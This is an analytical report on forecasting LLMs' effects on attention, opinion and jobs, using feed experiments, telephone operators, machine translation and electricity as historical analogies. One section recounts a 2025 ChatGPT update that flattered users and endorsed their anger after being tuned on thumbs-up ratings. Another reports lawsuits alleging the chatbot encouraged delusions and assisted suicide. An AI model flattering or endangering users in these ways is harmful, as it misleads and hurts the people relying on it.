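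The 2020 experiments took a ranked feed away from people who had used one for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, also tested the effect of switching people from a chronological feed to a ranked one. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, for about seven weeks. Of these users, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

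Switching the algorithm off did not change political attitudes, which was also the result on Facebook, but switching it on moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. People who switched to the ranked feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Neither switch changed affective polarization or party loyalty.

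The ranked feed contained more conservative posts (17.1%, against 14.6% in the chronological feed) and far fewer from news organisations (11.3%, against 26.7%). It also led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. That would explain why switching off the algorithm did so little. This finding also supports the critics of the earlier Facebook study, since the algorithm had influenced choices that looked like the users' own.

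Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that people who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed may react differently from people who kept the default, even after adjusting for age, education and similar traits. The direction of the effect also depends on how X had set up its ranking in 2023. More generally, an experiment on existing users can miss an effect that occurred when they first started. More than a billion people already use AI, so researchers have limited time left to recruit people who haven't started.

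### From individuals to a society

All these experiments changed some people's feeds and left everyone else's alone. A simple model shows what they can measure. Let $T_i$ be 1 if person $i$ has a ranked feed and 0 if not, let $\bar{T}$ be the share of the population with ranked feeds, and let $y_i$ be the part of the person's hostility to the other party that comes from ranking:

$$y_i = \alpha\,T_i + \beta\,\bar{T}$$

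An experiment compares people with $T_i = 1$ and $T_i = 0$ in the same society. $\bar{T}$ is the same for both groups, so the difference between them is $\alpha$. Ranking everyone's feed would change hostility by $\alpha + \beta$. The term $\beta$ covers effects that reach people through others, such as friends who repeat what they saw or politicians who write angrier posts to suit the ranking. The Polish party's posts, for example, also reached people with chronological feeds. The experiments don't determine the size or sign of $\beta$.

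The length of the experiments also matters. Nyhan and colleagues say their design can't capture effects that accumulate over years. According to the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, Gauthier and colleagues suggest that opinions on current issues may shift within weeks, while party identity takes much longer to change.

In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Cunningham, an economist who had worked at Facebook and Twitter, estimates that the Facebook experiments changed affective polarization by less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a rise of 1.1 in the United States over forty years. Cunningham thinks the total effect of social media is probably 10 or 20 times what the experiments would measure, after allowing for factors such as duration and the influence of friends and family. The total effect could then be as much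 as 0.6 standard deviations, or just over half the rise. Cunningham also writes that the results are consistent with social media causing the whole rise, but that would require a multiplier of about 37.

Other evidence makes a share that large unlikely. As Cunningham notes, polarization had been rising for twenty years before social media existed, much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access, and other countries with social media didn't see a similar rise. These comparisons limit the estimate more than the experiments do. Forecasters could make similar comparisons for LLMs by following countries or age groups that adopt them at different times.

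The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes that platforms exempt a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months and publish the combined results. These longer experiments would measure slower effects on individuals, but they still would not capture $\beta$.

### Flattery, advertising and companionship

Developers can tune chatbots on users' approval much as platforms tune feeds on engagement. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that praised users' bad ideas and endorsed their doubts and anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. The chatbot's behavior changed because the company had changed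 the relative weights of the signals it optimized, as Facebook had done with its feed in 2018.

Users in a trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the numbers and had no specific test for flattery. Milli and colleagues had found a similar gap between what people respond to and what they value on reflection. OpenAI corrected the problem within days because the flattery was obvious. A slight increase in agreeableness that kept people chatting a little longer would be much harder to notice.

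Advertising gives companies a reason to want longer conversations. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised that advertisers would not influence answers and said it did not optimise for time spent. Outsiders can't easily check the second statement without published experiments like those the Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends for feeds.

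Some people also use chatbots for company. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by the charity Common Sense Media, 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) found that only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, but ChatGPT then received 18 billion messages a week, so this was still nearly 50 million a day. The 1.9% doesn't conflict with the survey results, because the survey counted people and included other products.

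There is less experimental evidence on companionship than on feeds. In 2025 Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different topics. People who used it more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use. The study also shares the limits of the feed experiments, since it followed individuals for only a few weeks.

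In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI companions and the harms of chatbot flattery took most observers by surprise, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. They add that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts were eerily accurate about the technology itself but mostly wrong about its social effects. Forecasts about recommender feeds had a similar record. People expected filter bubbles and radicalisation, but the clearest effect so far of switching on an algorithmic feed was a modest shift in opinions about current issues on one platform.

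### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

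The complaints contain allegations about particular cases, so they can't show how often chatbots harm people or whether those people would have come to harm anyway. They are better evidence of how fast institutions react. More than 40 states sued Meta over harm to young users in October 2023, seventeen years after Facebook introduced its news feed. Florida sued OpenAI less than four years after ChatGPT's release. A forecaster who used the social media timetable would have expected the first state lawsuit around 2039. Experience with social media probably made the states quicker to sue, so assuming the same delay would be a mistake even if the harms were identical.

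### Where chatbots differ from feeds

A feed chooses what to show people without being asked, while a chatbot mostly answers requests. Chatbot users therefore have more control over the subject, and those who never raise politics may never get a political answer. But the difference is shrinking. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some subscribers daily briefings they hadn't individually requested, and a chatbot can end any answer with a question that invites another message.

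Chatbots also write new text instead of ranking other people's posts. No one has to write angrier posts to reach a chatbot's users, which removes one of the main ways that feeds might affect a whole society. But a chatbot can write hostile or flattering messages for one person in a private conversation, even if nobody has posted anything like them. Outsiders can audit a feed by collecting its posts, but they can't see those conversations unless users share them.

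Whether a company benefits from longer use depends on how it earns money. An extra hour on an advertising-funded feed brings in more revenue, while an extra hour from a subscriber on a fixed monthly fee only uses more computing power. The company still wants that subscriber to renew, however. Businesses that pay for LLMs to write code or process documents want the work done correctly and quickly, so flattery has little value to them, and more time spent may just mean that the model is slow.

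Another difference, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, is that companies can update the models behind feeds cheaply and often, while the largest LLMs are so expensive to train that developers update them only at long intervals. This should slow the feedback between users and chatbots. But developers can change a chatbot's manner without training a new model from scratch, as the GPT-4o episode shows, so the difference is smaller than the cost of training suggests.

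### Marks on the six tests

The ratings below are for chatbots that people use in their own time. The ratings for time spent differ from those for the opinions people express.

| Test | Time spent | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome | Match: experiments recorded time on the platform | Partial match: most experiments changed the ranking, not whether people used the platform |
| Same adopter and rules | Match: individuals sign up to a free product | Match: individuals sign up to a free product |
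| Same range of use | Mismatch: people open a feed to browse, but a chatbot often to finish a task | Partial match: both cover politics among much else, but a chatbot mostly when asked |
| Same error conditions | Partial match: excessive use builds up unnoticed in both, but a chatbot can also waste time with wrong answers | Partial match: users may not notice a slant in either, but they can question a chatbot |
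| Same feedback | Partial match: developers tune both on users' reactions, but subscriptions don't reward extra minutes | Partial match: approval shapes both, but no authors compete for a chatbot's attention |
| Similar pace of improvement | Partial match: platforms kept improving feeds at a single task | Mismatch: feeds pass on what people write, while LLMs' own arguments improve with each model |

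In forecasts of the impact of LLMs, the history of recommender systems gets a weight of 0.58 for effects on time and 0.50 for effects on opinions. It gets no weight for effects on work, because nobody measured how feeds affected the quality or quantity of paid work.

The history of recommender systems can inform forecasts of effects on attention and opinion. It suggests that tuning a chatbot for engagement would noticeably increase the time people spend with it, and that opinions would shift by around a tenth of a standard deviation or less in the first months, with larger shifts among new users than among people who stop. It doesn't provide a reliable estimate of these effects on a whole society over ten years. It also can't provide a base rate for individual adoption, because platforms made ranked feeds the default and 76% of the X users in the 2023 experiment already had one. The feed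 experiments recorded no useful data on employment, market concentration, chains of machine error or unequal treatment.

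## Telephone switching and machine translation

The histories of lending, search, trading and social media contain almost no usable figures on employment, so forecasts about jobs need other cases. Telephone switching and machine translation have much better records. Telephone companies replaced switchboard operators with machinery over several decades, and economists have traced individual operators through the census. Machine translation has competed with human translators for about twenty years, and the technology behind LLMs originated in that field.

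### Operators before and after the dial

In a manual exchange, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. With mechanical switching, callers turned a dial and equipment at the exchange completed the circuit. The cutover took a few minutes, and in cities of up to 100,000 people it usually covered the whole city at once. Larger cities tended to switch earlier, but similar cities sometimes switched many years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, waited until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross collected the dates from AT&T's archives and local newspapers. Adjusting for city size, they compared about 2,850 cities, 261 of which had a cutover by 1940.

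In the converted cities, the employment of young women as operators fell by 50–80%, immediately and permanently. But the occupation as a whole had a very different history. The counts below come from the census figures that Feigenbaum and Gross report.

| | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators in the telephone industry | 134,600 | 182,000 | 152,700 |
| Of these, white, American-born women aged 16–25 | 92,200 | 107,800 | 42,500 |
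| Operators at other employers' switchboards | 5,700 | 22,800 | 41,200 |
| Share of AT&T's telephones with dials | almost none | 32% | 60% |

By 1940 most of AT&T's telephones had dials, yet the country had 38% more operators than in 1920. The network had grown enormously, and hotels, hospitals and large firms had set up their own switchboards. Even so, the telephone industry had fewer jobs for young women, because machines took over simple local calls and companies preferred experienced operators for the long-distance and emergency calls that still needed them. A forecaster who expects the number of paralegals to fall by 65%, based on the cities that automated their exchanges, is applying a figure for young workers to a whole occupation.

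Because most women changed their names when they married, Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees on a genealogy website to follow about 27,000 women already working as operators from one census to the next. They compared these women with other working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhoods. A cutover made an operator 8 percentage points less likely to still be an operator ten years later, reducing the usual tendency to stay in the job by about a third. Operators over 25 were also about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Those who did work were in occupations that paid about 5% less than those of former operators in cities without a cutover. That figure uses each occupation's typical pay in 1940, so it misses any woman who kept the same kind of job at a lower wage.

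A 1933 government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities found that, a year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again, 33 had found jobs elsewhere and 27 had done neither. Many had been out of work for a time and earned less afterwards.

Women who reached working age after the cutover did better. In converted cities, the share of young working women who were operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists or secretaries rose by 0.5 points. Secretarial work paid about as much as operating a switchboard, and restaurant work paid less. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before.

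Overall employment among young women hardly changed, but this result is less certain than the fall in operator jobs. The estimated change is 0.03 percentage points with a standard error of 0.43, so the 90% confidence interval just includes a fall of 0.66 points, which is the size of the entire loss in operator jobs. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, employment did fall after cutovers, so the recovery seems to have depended on other employers wanting to hire.

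### Why AT&T took decades

In 1889, an inventor demonstrated that a machine could connect telephone calls. AT&T installed its first dial telephones thirty years later and converted its last manual exchange in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) attributes the delay largely to how many other activities depended on the operator.

Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote the billing tickets, looked up numbers and helped confused callers. Before removing operators, AT&T had to replace telephones and directories, rewire exchanges, teach the public to dial and persuade regulators to approve new rates. It also had to change its numbers, because callers had asked for exchanges by name, and nobody could dial a name until AT&T put letters next to the digits. Preparing one exchange typically took two to three years.

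The machinery also saved little money in small towns. With $n$ subscribers, the number of possible connections is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

A town with 1,000 subscribers has about half a million possible connections, while a city with 45,000 has about a billion. Manual switching became unmanageable in large cities long before it caused trouble in small towns, so dial service spread to smaller places only as the equipment improved and the towns grew. The Depression and the Second World War slowed its spread further.

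Feigenbaum and Gross distinguish tasks that a machine can take over on its own from tasks tied to many others. That distinction is more useful for forecasting the impact of LLMs than the ninety-year timeline. A law firm can let an LLM draft letters without changing anything else. If it wants an LLM to run its cases from first call to final bill, it will have to rebuild much of its operation, as AT&T did, although software is quicker to change than wiring.

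### Cash machines and bank tellers

Bessen's account of bank tellers is the usual counterexample to the case of telephone operators. Cash machines took over the teller's most common task, but they also made branches cheaper to run. Banks opened more branches, and the tellers who remained spent more of their time selling services. The number of tellers in the United States therefore kept growing for decades after the first cash machines appeared.

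Teller employment stopped growing around the end of the 2000s. Customers began to bank by computer and phone, banks closed branches, and by the early 2020s official counts of tellers were down by more than a third. Employment had held up while cash machines did part of the job and people still visited branches. A forecaster would have classified the case as growth or decline depending on whether the data ended or started in 2007.

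### From phrases to whole sentences

Machine translation also started slowly. The first notable experiment ran on an IBM computer in 1954, according to an essay by Frey, who co-wrote the 2013 estimate of jobs at risk from computers. A critical American report in 1966 led governments to cut research funding. Free online translation arrived in 1997, and Google Translate in 2006.

Google's early system was statistical. It divided a sentence into short phrases, looked up how people had translated each one before, and searched for the combination that fitted best. In its simplest form, such a system takes a foreign sentence $f$ and looks for the English sentence $e$ with the highest value of

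$$P(f \mid e)\,P(e)$$

$P(f \mid e)$ measures how well the phrases correspond, and $P(e)$ measures how natural the English sounds. The method struggled when a word's meaning depended on a distant part of the sentence. For example, the German *Bank* can mean "bench" or "bank", and the word that shows which is meant may be a verb at the other end of the sentence.

In late 2016 Google began replacing this with a neural network that takes in the whole sentence and writes the translation one piece at a time:

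$$P(e \mid f) = \prod_t P(e_t \mid e_1, \dots, e_{t-1}, f)$$

Each new piece $e_t$ depends on the original text $f$ and on everything written so far. An LLM makes the same calculation with the user's prompt in place of $f$. The transformer also came out of this work. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) recounts how Google's researchers developed it in 2017 and tested it on translation. Human translators had supplied much of the data. Their software stored each sentence beside its translation for reuse, and developers could train systems on the same pairs.

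Machine translation is technically closer to LLMs than any other past case. Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* points out that translators had already faced this competition for over five years when other office workers began to worry about it.

### Translators' jobs since 2010

Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labor markets in the United States after Google released Translate as an app in 2010. Where people took more interest in Google Translate, employment of translators and interpreters grew less. Frey says about 28,000 more of these jobs would have appeared between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. Demand in job advertisements also weakened for all five foreign languages they studied (Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German), though less in IT and engineering.

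Places where many people use Google Translate may differ in other ways that affect translators. The researchers tried to account for this by isolating differences in use that should be otherwise unrelated to translators' jobs, and by checking for effects where none should exist. The results held up, so this is fairly good evidence. VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025) describes the result as a decline in employment in areas with higher adoption. However, the 28,000 missing jobs are mostly ones that were never created, which did not require dismissing anyone.

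This is how the profession could look healthy for so long. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the expected mass loss of translators' jobs had not happened, and that the work was proving hard to automate fully. The data company Lightcast's *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) likewise reported that translation apps had not reduced job postings for language professionals. It drew on *Not lost in translation*, an OECD study of online vacancies in ten countries from 2015 to 2019. Neither report shows how many jobs there would have been without the software, which Llanos-Paredes and Frey tried to estimate.

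The later figures are worse. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026) reports that the number of American translators and interpreters has fallen markedly in the past five years. Their share of all US employment is almost 20% below its peak, and their typical wages are consistently below the average for the whole economy for the first time. These data cover only employees, and freelancers have probably done worse.

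The newspaper dates the start of the trouble to about 2010, when the number of translators nearly stopped growing and their pay began to decline relative to the average. The timing matches the findings of Llanos-Paredes and Frey. The number of translators began to fall roughly a decade later.

### Correcting the machine for less money

Translators' work changed before their numbers fell. Many agencies stopped paying people to translate from scratch and now send them machine output to correct, which the trade calls post-editing. Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television programmes in Czech, told the Financial Times that one large agency had cut its rate from \$5 per minute of video to \$1.50 for post-editing. To earn the same per hour, a subtitler would have to work 3.3 times as fast. Another translator said agencies had cut rates per word by about half.

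Agencies assume that correcting machine output is quicker than translating. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English, disagrees, because a careful check means studying both the original and the machine's version, which Rawson considers two or three times harder than translating. Several other translators described the work as stressful and dull. These few unhappy interviewees may not be typical, but *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) also reports that translators dislike post-editing and that some platforms impose it on them at poor rates.

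Simple arithmetic shows how pay can fall while the number of jobs stays the same:

$$\text{hourly pay} = \text{rate per word} \times \text{words per hour}$$

$$\text{translators needed} = \frac{\text{words to translate}}{\text{words per hour} \times \text{hours per translator}}$$

Suppose a translator translates 400 words an hour at 10 cents a word and earns \$40. Correcting machine output instead, the same translator completes 600 words an hour at 5 cents a word and earns \$30. If lower prices lead clients to order 50% more text, agencies need the same number of translators as before. Employment statistics would then show no change, even though translators' hourly pay had fallen by a quarter.

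The industry's revenue is broadly consistent with this. Frey reports that it grew from \$33.5 billion to \$37 billion between 2012 and 2021, or about 10%. US consumer prices rose by about 18% over those years, so clients were spending less in real terms, presumably for much more text.

Automation can also change who does the work. Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse post-editing, and less skilled people are taking their place. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* describes a split market, with continued demand for excellent translators at the top, pressure at the bottom, and healthy employment in the technical jobs around translation.

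Dial switching therefore hurt beginners more, because it removed their openings and left the difficult calls to senior operators. Machine translation hurt experienced translators more, because post-editing took away the work they valued and agencies now hire lower-paid people for the rest. Whether LLMs hurt beginners or veterans more will probably depend on which tasks they leave to people, so a forecast for an occupation should give separate figures for jobs, pay and openings for newcomers.

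| | Number of jobs | Pay | Openings for newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | Up 35% in the telephone industry in the 1920s, down 16% in the 1930s | Former operators' occupations paid about 5% less | Young operators down 50–80% after a cutover |
| Translators | Growth slowed to a crawl around 2010; share of employment now almost 20% below its peak | Cuts of 50–70% in some rates; wages now below average | No good figures, though less skilled people are entering |

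### How much of the record is already about LLMs

Some of what has happened to translators is an effect of LLMs, because clients could translate with ChatGPT as soon as it was released in November 2022. Anyone who uses the whole record as a base rate for the impact of LLMs is therefore partly using that impact to predict itself, and will be too confident if the forecast and the record agree.

The remedy is to divide the evidence by date. New translation projects on large online marketplaces fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's release, according to figures cited by the Financial Times. This decline falls entirely within the LLM period. The fall in employment over the past five years covers time both before and after the release. The estimate of 28,000 missing jobs runs to 2023 but mostly covers earlier years.

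*AI-Driven Human Task Substitution*, a study from the business school INSEAD, comes closest to separating the two. It examined transactions on one large online labor market around two events, Google's introduction of neural translation in 2016–17 and the release of ChatGPT. Google's system noticeably reduced demand for ordinary translation but had no detectable effect on demand for "transcreation", such as adapting an advertising slogan to another culture. ChatGPT reduced demand for both, and by substantially more. An earlier version, *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, also found that individual translators completed fewer jobs after the 2016 change.

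Machine translation therefore affected translators before LLMs, so the objection doesn't make the case useless. But the earlier effect was much milder. A forecaster using only evidence up to October 2022 would have expected translators to face slower growth, lower rates and duller work, and would have thought creative work fairly safe. That forecast would have been too optimistic for translators.

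### One task and many

Another objection is that a switch or a translation program does one task, while an LLM does many. The INSEAD study supports this objection, since the general system threatened a kind of translation that had been safe from the narrow one. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a related result by Qiao and colleagues. After ChatGPT's release, freelance translators completed fewer tasks and earned less, while freelance web developers completed more and earned more. Forecasters could not have predicted both results from the history of any single occupation.

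Feigenbaum and Gross argue that their case has wider relevance because the dial removed jobs more abruptly than most modern technology will, and local economies adjusted anyway. This is reassuring only if displaced workers can find other work. Women who could no longer become operators became typists, secretaries and waitresses, jobs that a telephone exchange could not do. A would-be paralegal who turns to bookkeeping or customer service may find that LLMs can do much of that work too.

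The objection therefore applies more to the younger women's success than to the older operators' losses. The older operators lost out because a machine took over their main task, which a general tool could also do. The next generation's success depended on the machine being unable to do anything else, so the older operators' losses are a better guide to the impact of LLMs.

### Marks on the six tests

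These marks apply to forecasts of jobs and pay in occupations whose main task an LLM can do. The marks for translation cover the period before ChatGPT.

| Test | Telephone switching | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome | Match: the census counted operators and allows researchers to follow them | Partial match: surveys count translators, but often miss freelancers |
| Same adopter and rules | Mismatch: a regulated near-monopoly decided | Partial match: many agencies and clients decided, but few of the workers were their employees |
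| Same range of use | Mismatch: the equipment only connected calls | Partial match: the software handled any subject, but only to translate |
| Same error conditions | Mismatch: callers noticed a wrong number at once | Match: a fluent mistake can escape anyone who doesn't read the original |
| Same feedback | Mismatch: callers' reactions didn't retrain the equipment | Partial match: translators' work trained later systems, but developers tune LLMs to many other goals |
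| Similar pace of improvement | Mismatch: the equipment improved over decades | Partial match: quality jumped in 2016 but otherwise rose gradually |

Machine translation gets a weight of 0.58 and telephone switching 0.17. The data on telephone operators are far better, but the weights measure only how similar the conditions are to those for large language models.

The translators' history suggests that paralegals will see lower fees per document and slower hiring before any fall in total employment. A forecaster who watches only total employment may miss the effect for years. Pay per document and the number of people hired straight from training would show it earlier, but few statistical offices publish either.

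## Electricity and personal computers

Because people use LLMs for so many kinds of work, economists have compared them with electricity and computers, which spread to nearly every industry. Both had large effects that took decades to arrive, so a forecaster who accepts the comparison should expect LLMs to have large effects that also arrive slowly.

### General-purpose technologies

In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described three features of what they called general-purpose technologies: most sectors of the economy use them, they keep improving for a long time, and they prompt further inventions in the sectors that use them. Electric motors, for example, made household refrigerators practical, and refrigerators increased the demand for electricity, which gave power companies a reason to build better generators.

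The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) suggests that generative AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity and personal computers, because people in many occupations use it for many purposes. Among people who had used it at work in the previous week, at least a quarter had used it for each of ten listed tasks, from coding to tutoring. This is good evidence of widespread use, and LLMs have certainly kept improving. Whether they will lead to further inventions is hard to establish early, because inventions that depend on a new technology can take decades to appear.

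### Electric motors in old factories

The best-known account of the delay is *The Dynamo and the Computer* by the economic historian Paul David (1990). Thomas Edison opened the first central power stations in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to supply half. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, about 40 years after Edison's stations opened. David applied to dynamos the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age could be seen "everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

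A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft to each machine. The machines had to stand near the shaft, so owners arranged them over several floors. The whole shaft turned even when only one machine was in use. When owners first bought an electric motor, they usually put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else.

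The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines on a single floor in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the others. David estimated that the spread of motors could account for about half of the speed-up in productivity growth in the 1920s. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that workers also gained more autonomy, which required different hiring and training.

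Factory owners had good reasons to delay electrification. Their old buildings still worked, electricity was expensive at first, and few engineers knew how to design a factory around it. Fast-growing industries, which were building new plants anyway, tended to electrify first. A law firm that gives its paralegals a chatbot but doesn't change its procedures is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts that carried power to the machines.

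### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, uses this history to forecast the effects of AI. It separates four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as LLMs. Innovation turns these methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads, including changes to organisations, social norms and laws.

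Each stage has its own maximum speed. A developer might release a better model in the spring, and a software company might build it into a contract-checking program by the autumn. A law firm might buy the program the next year. But the firm may need several more years to change how it trains junior staff and bills clients, and it has no control over what courts require.

Errors also limit how fast developers can learn from experience. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, but it took over two decades because each round required driving on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect transformative economic effects to take decades even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. Their argument about decisions with serious consequences also relies on their inventory of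 predictive systems.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that the thesis covers the whole family of technologies that people call AI, along with similar ones that go by other names. This scope protects the thesis from the AI effect, the tendency to stop calling a technology AI once it works well, but also makes it less useful for forecasting LLMs. If chatbots spread in five years and hospital software in thirty, the family as a whole will still have spread slowly.

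The guide also describes the core of the thesis as almost tautological: AI has effects when people deploy it, and many steps lie between a better model and a changed society. Few people would dispute that, but those steps could still happen quickly. The claim that large effects will take decades therefore needs separate evidence, most of which comes from electricity and computers.

#### Coding and legal services

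Narayanan and Kapoor have since applied the thesis to particular occupations. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, from June 2026, treats coding agents as normal technology. Their original essay judged AI's effect on real software engineering to be modest. That judgement is out of date, given what coding agents can now do, and around 80% of programmers use generative AI at work. Programmers can use AI heavily and still keep their jobs, so the newer claim may hold. But "won't" has no end date, so a forecaster would have to turn it into a question such as how many software engineers the United States will employ in 2031.

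*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, written with Justin Curl, followed the same approach in February 2026. The guide had already given competition between lawyers as one reason legal costs might not fall. Suppose each side in a lawsuit files 20 motions at \$5,000 each. If an LLM halves the cost of a motion and each side files 40 to keep up, both still spend \$100,000, and the judge has 80 motions to read instead of 40. Law firms might then need as many paralegals as before, even though each document takes half the work.

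### Computers in 1984 and chatbots in 2024

Survey data seem to conflict with the claim that AI is spreading slowly. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, 39.4% of American adults under 65 used generative AI. Three years after IBM released its personal computer (PC), only about 20% used a computer. PCs took about 12 years to reach 40%, and the internet took about five.

The table compares the original figures with the ones the researchers now publish for the same month and with the latest figures. The overall shares come from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, and the recent shares of workers come from the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026).

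| | Computers, 1984 | Generative AI, August 2024, as first published | Generative AI, August 2024, revised | Generative AI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use it | about 20% | 39.4% | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 25% | 28.1% | 33% | 45% |

The revised figures show generative AI spreading at work faster than computers had, whereas the original figures showed it spreading about as fast. PCs took about 20 years to reach 66% of adults, and generative AI had reached a slightly smaller share after three and a half years.

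The starting dates are debatable. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) chose them partly by asking ChatGPT. Their working paper behind the first survey results, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, notes that three popular computers went on sale in 1977, four years before IBM's. Counting from 1977 would make computer adoption look even slower. The 1984 survey also asked whether people used "a computer", which would have included terminals connected to large office machines that were older than any PC. The earlier starting date and the broad survey question both strengthen the case that generative AI has spread faster.

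Workers with degrees were about twice as likely as others to use computers in 1984 and generative AI in 2024. But women used computers more than men did in 1984, mainly because many were secretaries, whereas men use generative AI more.

#### The price of a PC

The cheapest IBM PC cost \$1,565 in 1981, or more than \$5,000 in today's money, while anyone with a phone can use a chatbot for free. The difference in adoption between PCs and generative AI was mostly outside work, where people had to buy their own computers. About 34% of adults used generative AI outside their jobs in late 2024, compared with 5% who had used a computer at home in 1984. The gap was small at work, where employers paid for the computers.

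People will try a free product even if they expect little from it, whereas someone who spent a month's pay on a computer presumably expected a lot. Equal adoption therefore doesn't imply equal benefits. But a forecaster who only wants to know how many people will use LLMs shouldn't adjust for price, because the lower price of trying LLMs is a good reason to expect them to spread faster than PCs did.

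#### Hours of use

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that the comparison with PCs leaves out how much people use each technology. In August 2024, generative AI assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of American work hours. A typical productivity gain of 25% on those hours would raise overall output per hour by 0.1% to 0.9%. They think it is "quite possible" that generative AI has spread much more slowly than PCs did.

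According to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of work hours assisted by generative AI had risen to 6.3% by the second quarter of 2026. That is an increase of about half from 4.1% in late 2024, when the current series starts. The series uses the midpoint of a lower and an upper bound, which Bick and colleagues revised to 1% and 7% for late 2024. Their original range had a midpoint of 2%, so comparing it with the 2026 figure would wrongly suggest that use had tripled. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports that the share in computing occupations was already 9.2% at the end of 2024.

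The share of hours is roughly the share of workers who use the technology in a given week, multiplied by the share of their time that they spend with it:

$$6.3\% \approx 39.2\% \times 16\%$$

In 2024 the same calculation was roughly 28.2% × 15%. Time per user hardly changed, so most of the growth came from new users. These figures only weakly support the FRED Blog's conclusion that existing users are relying on AI more heavily. Workers estimated that AI saved them 2.2% of all work hours, up from 1.6%.

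Nobody recorded how many hours people spent at computers in 1984. But a quarter of workers used them, so an average of ten hours a week per user would have matched today's 6.3%. Many users were secretaries and clerks who probably spent much longer than that typing, so Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right about intensity.

Hours of use become a worse measure of intensity as LLMs improve. Bick and colleagues ask workers how long they spend using AI, so a programmer who gives an agent a six-hour task and spends half an hour checking the result may report half an hour of use. If the next model needs only ten minutes of checking, measured intensity falls even though the agent does the same work. To compare LLMs with earlier technologies, researchers would also have to ask how much of a firm's output AI produced.

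In the task data, use still appears shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use generative AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks have an adoption rate above 50% among the people who perform them. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries use it, although a common method of rating jobs by what AI could do predicts 61%. The St. Louis Fed economists point to privacy rules and the serious consequences of errors in such work. People use it more than predicted for researching laws and precedents, which is much of what paralegals do. Workers who have used AI for at least six months use it for more tasks, so workers will probably find more uses for it as they gain experience.

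### Software that needs no new factories

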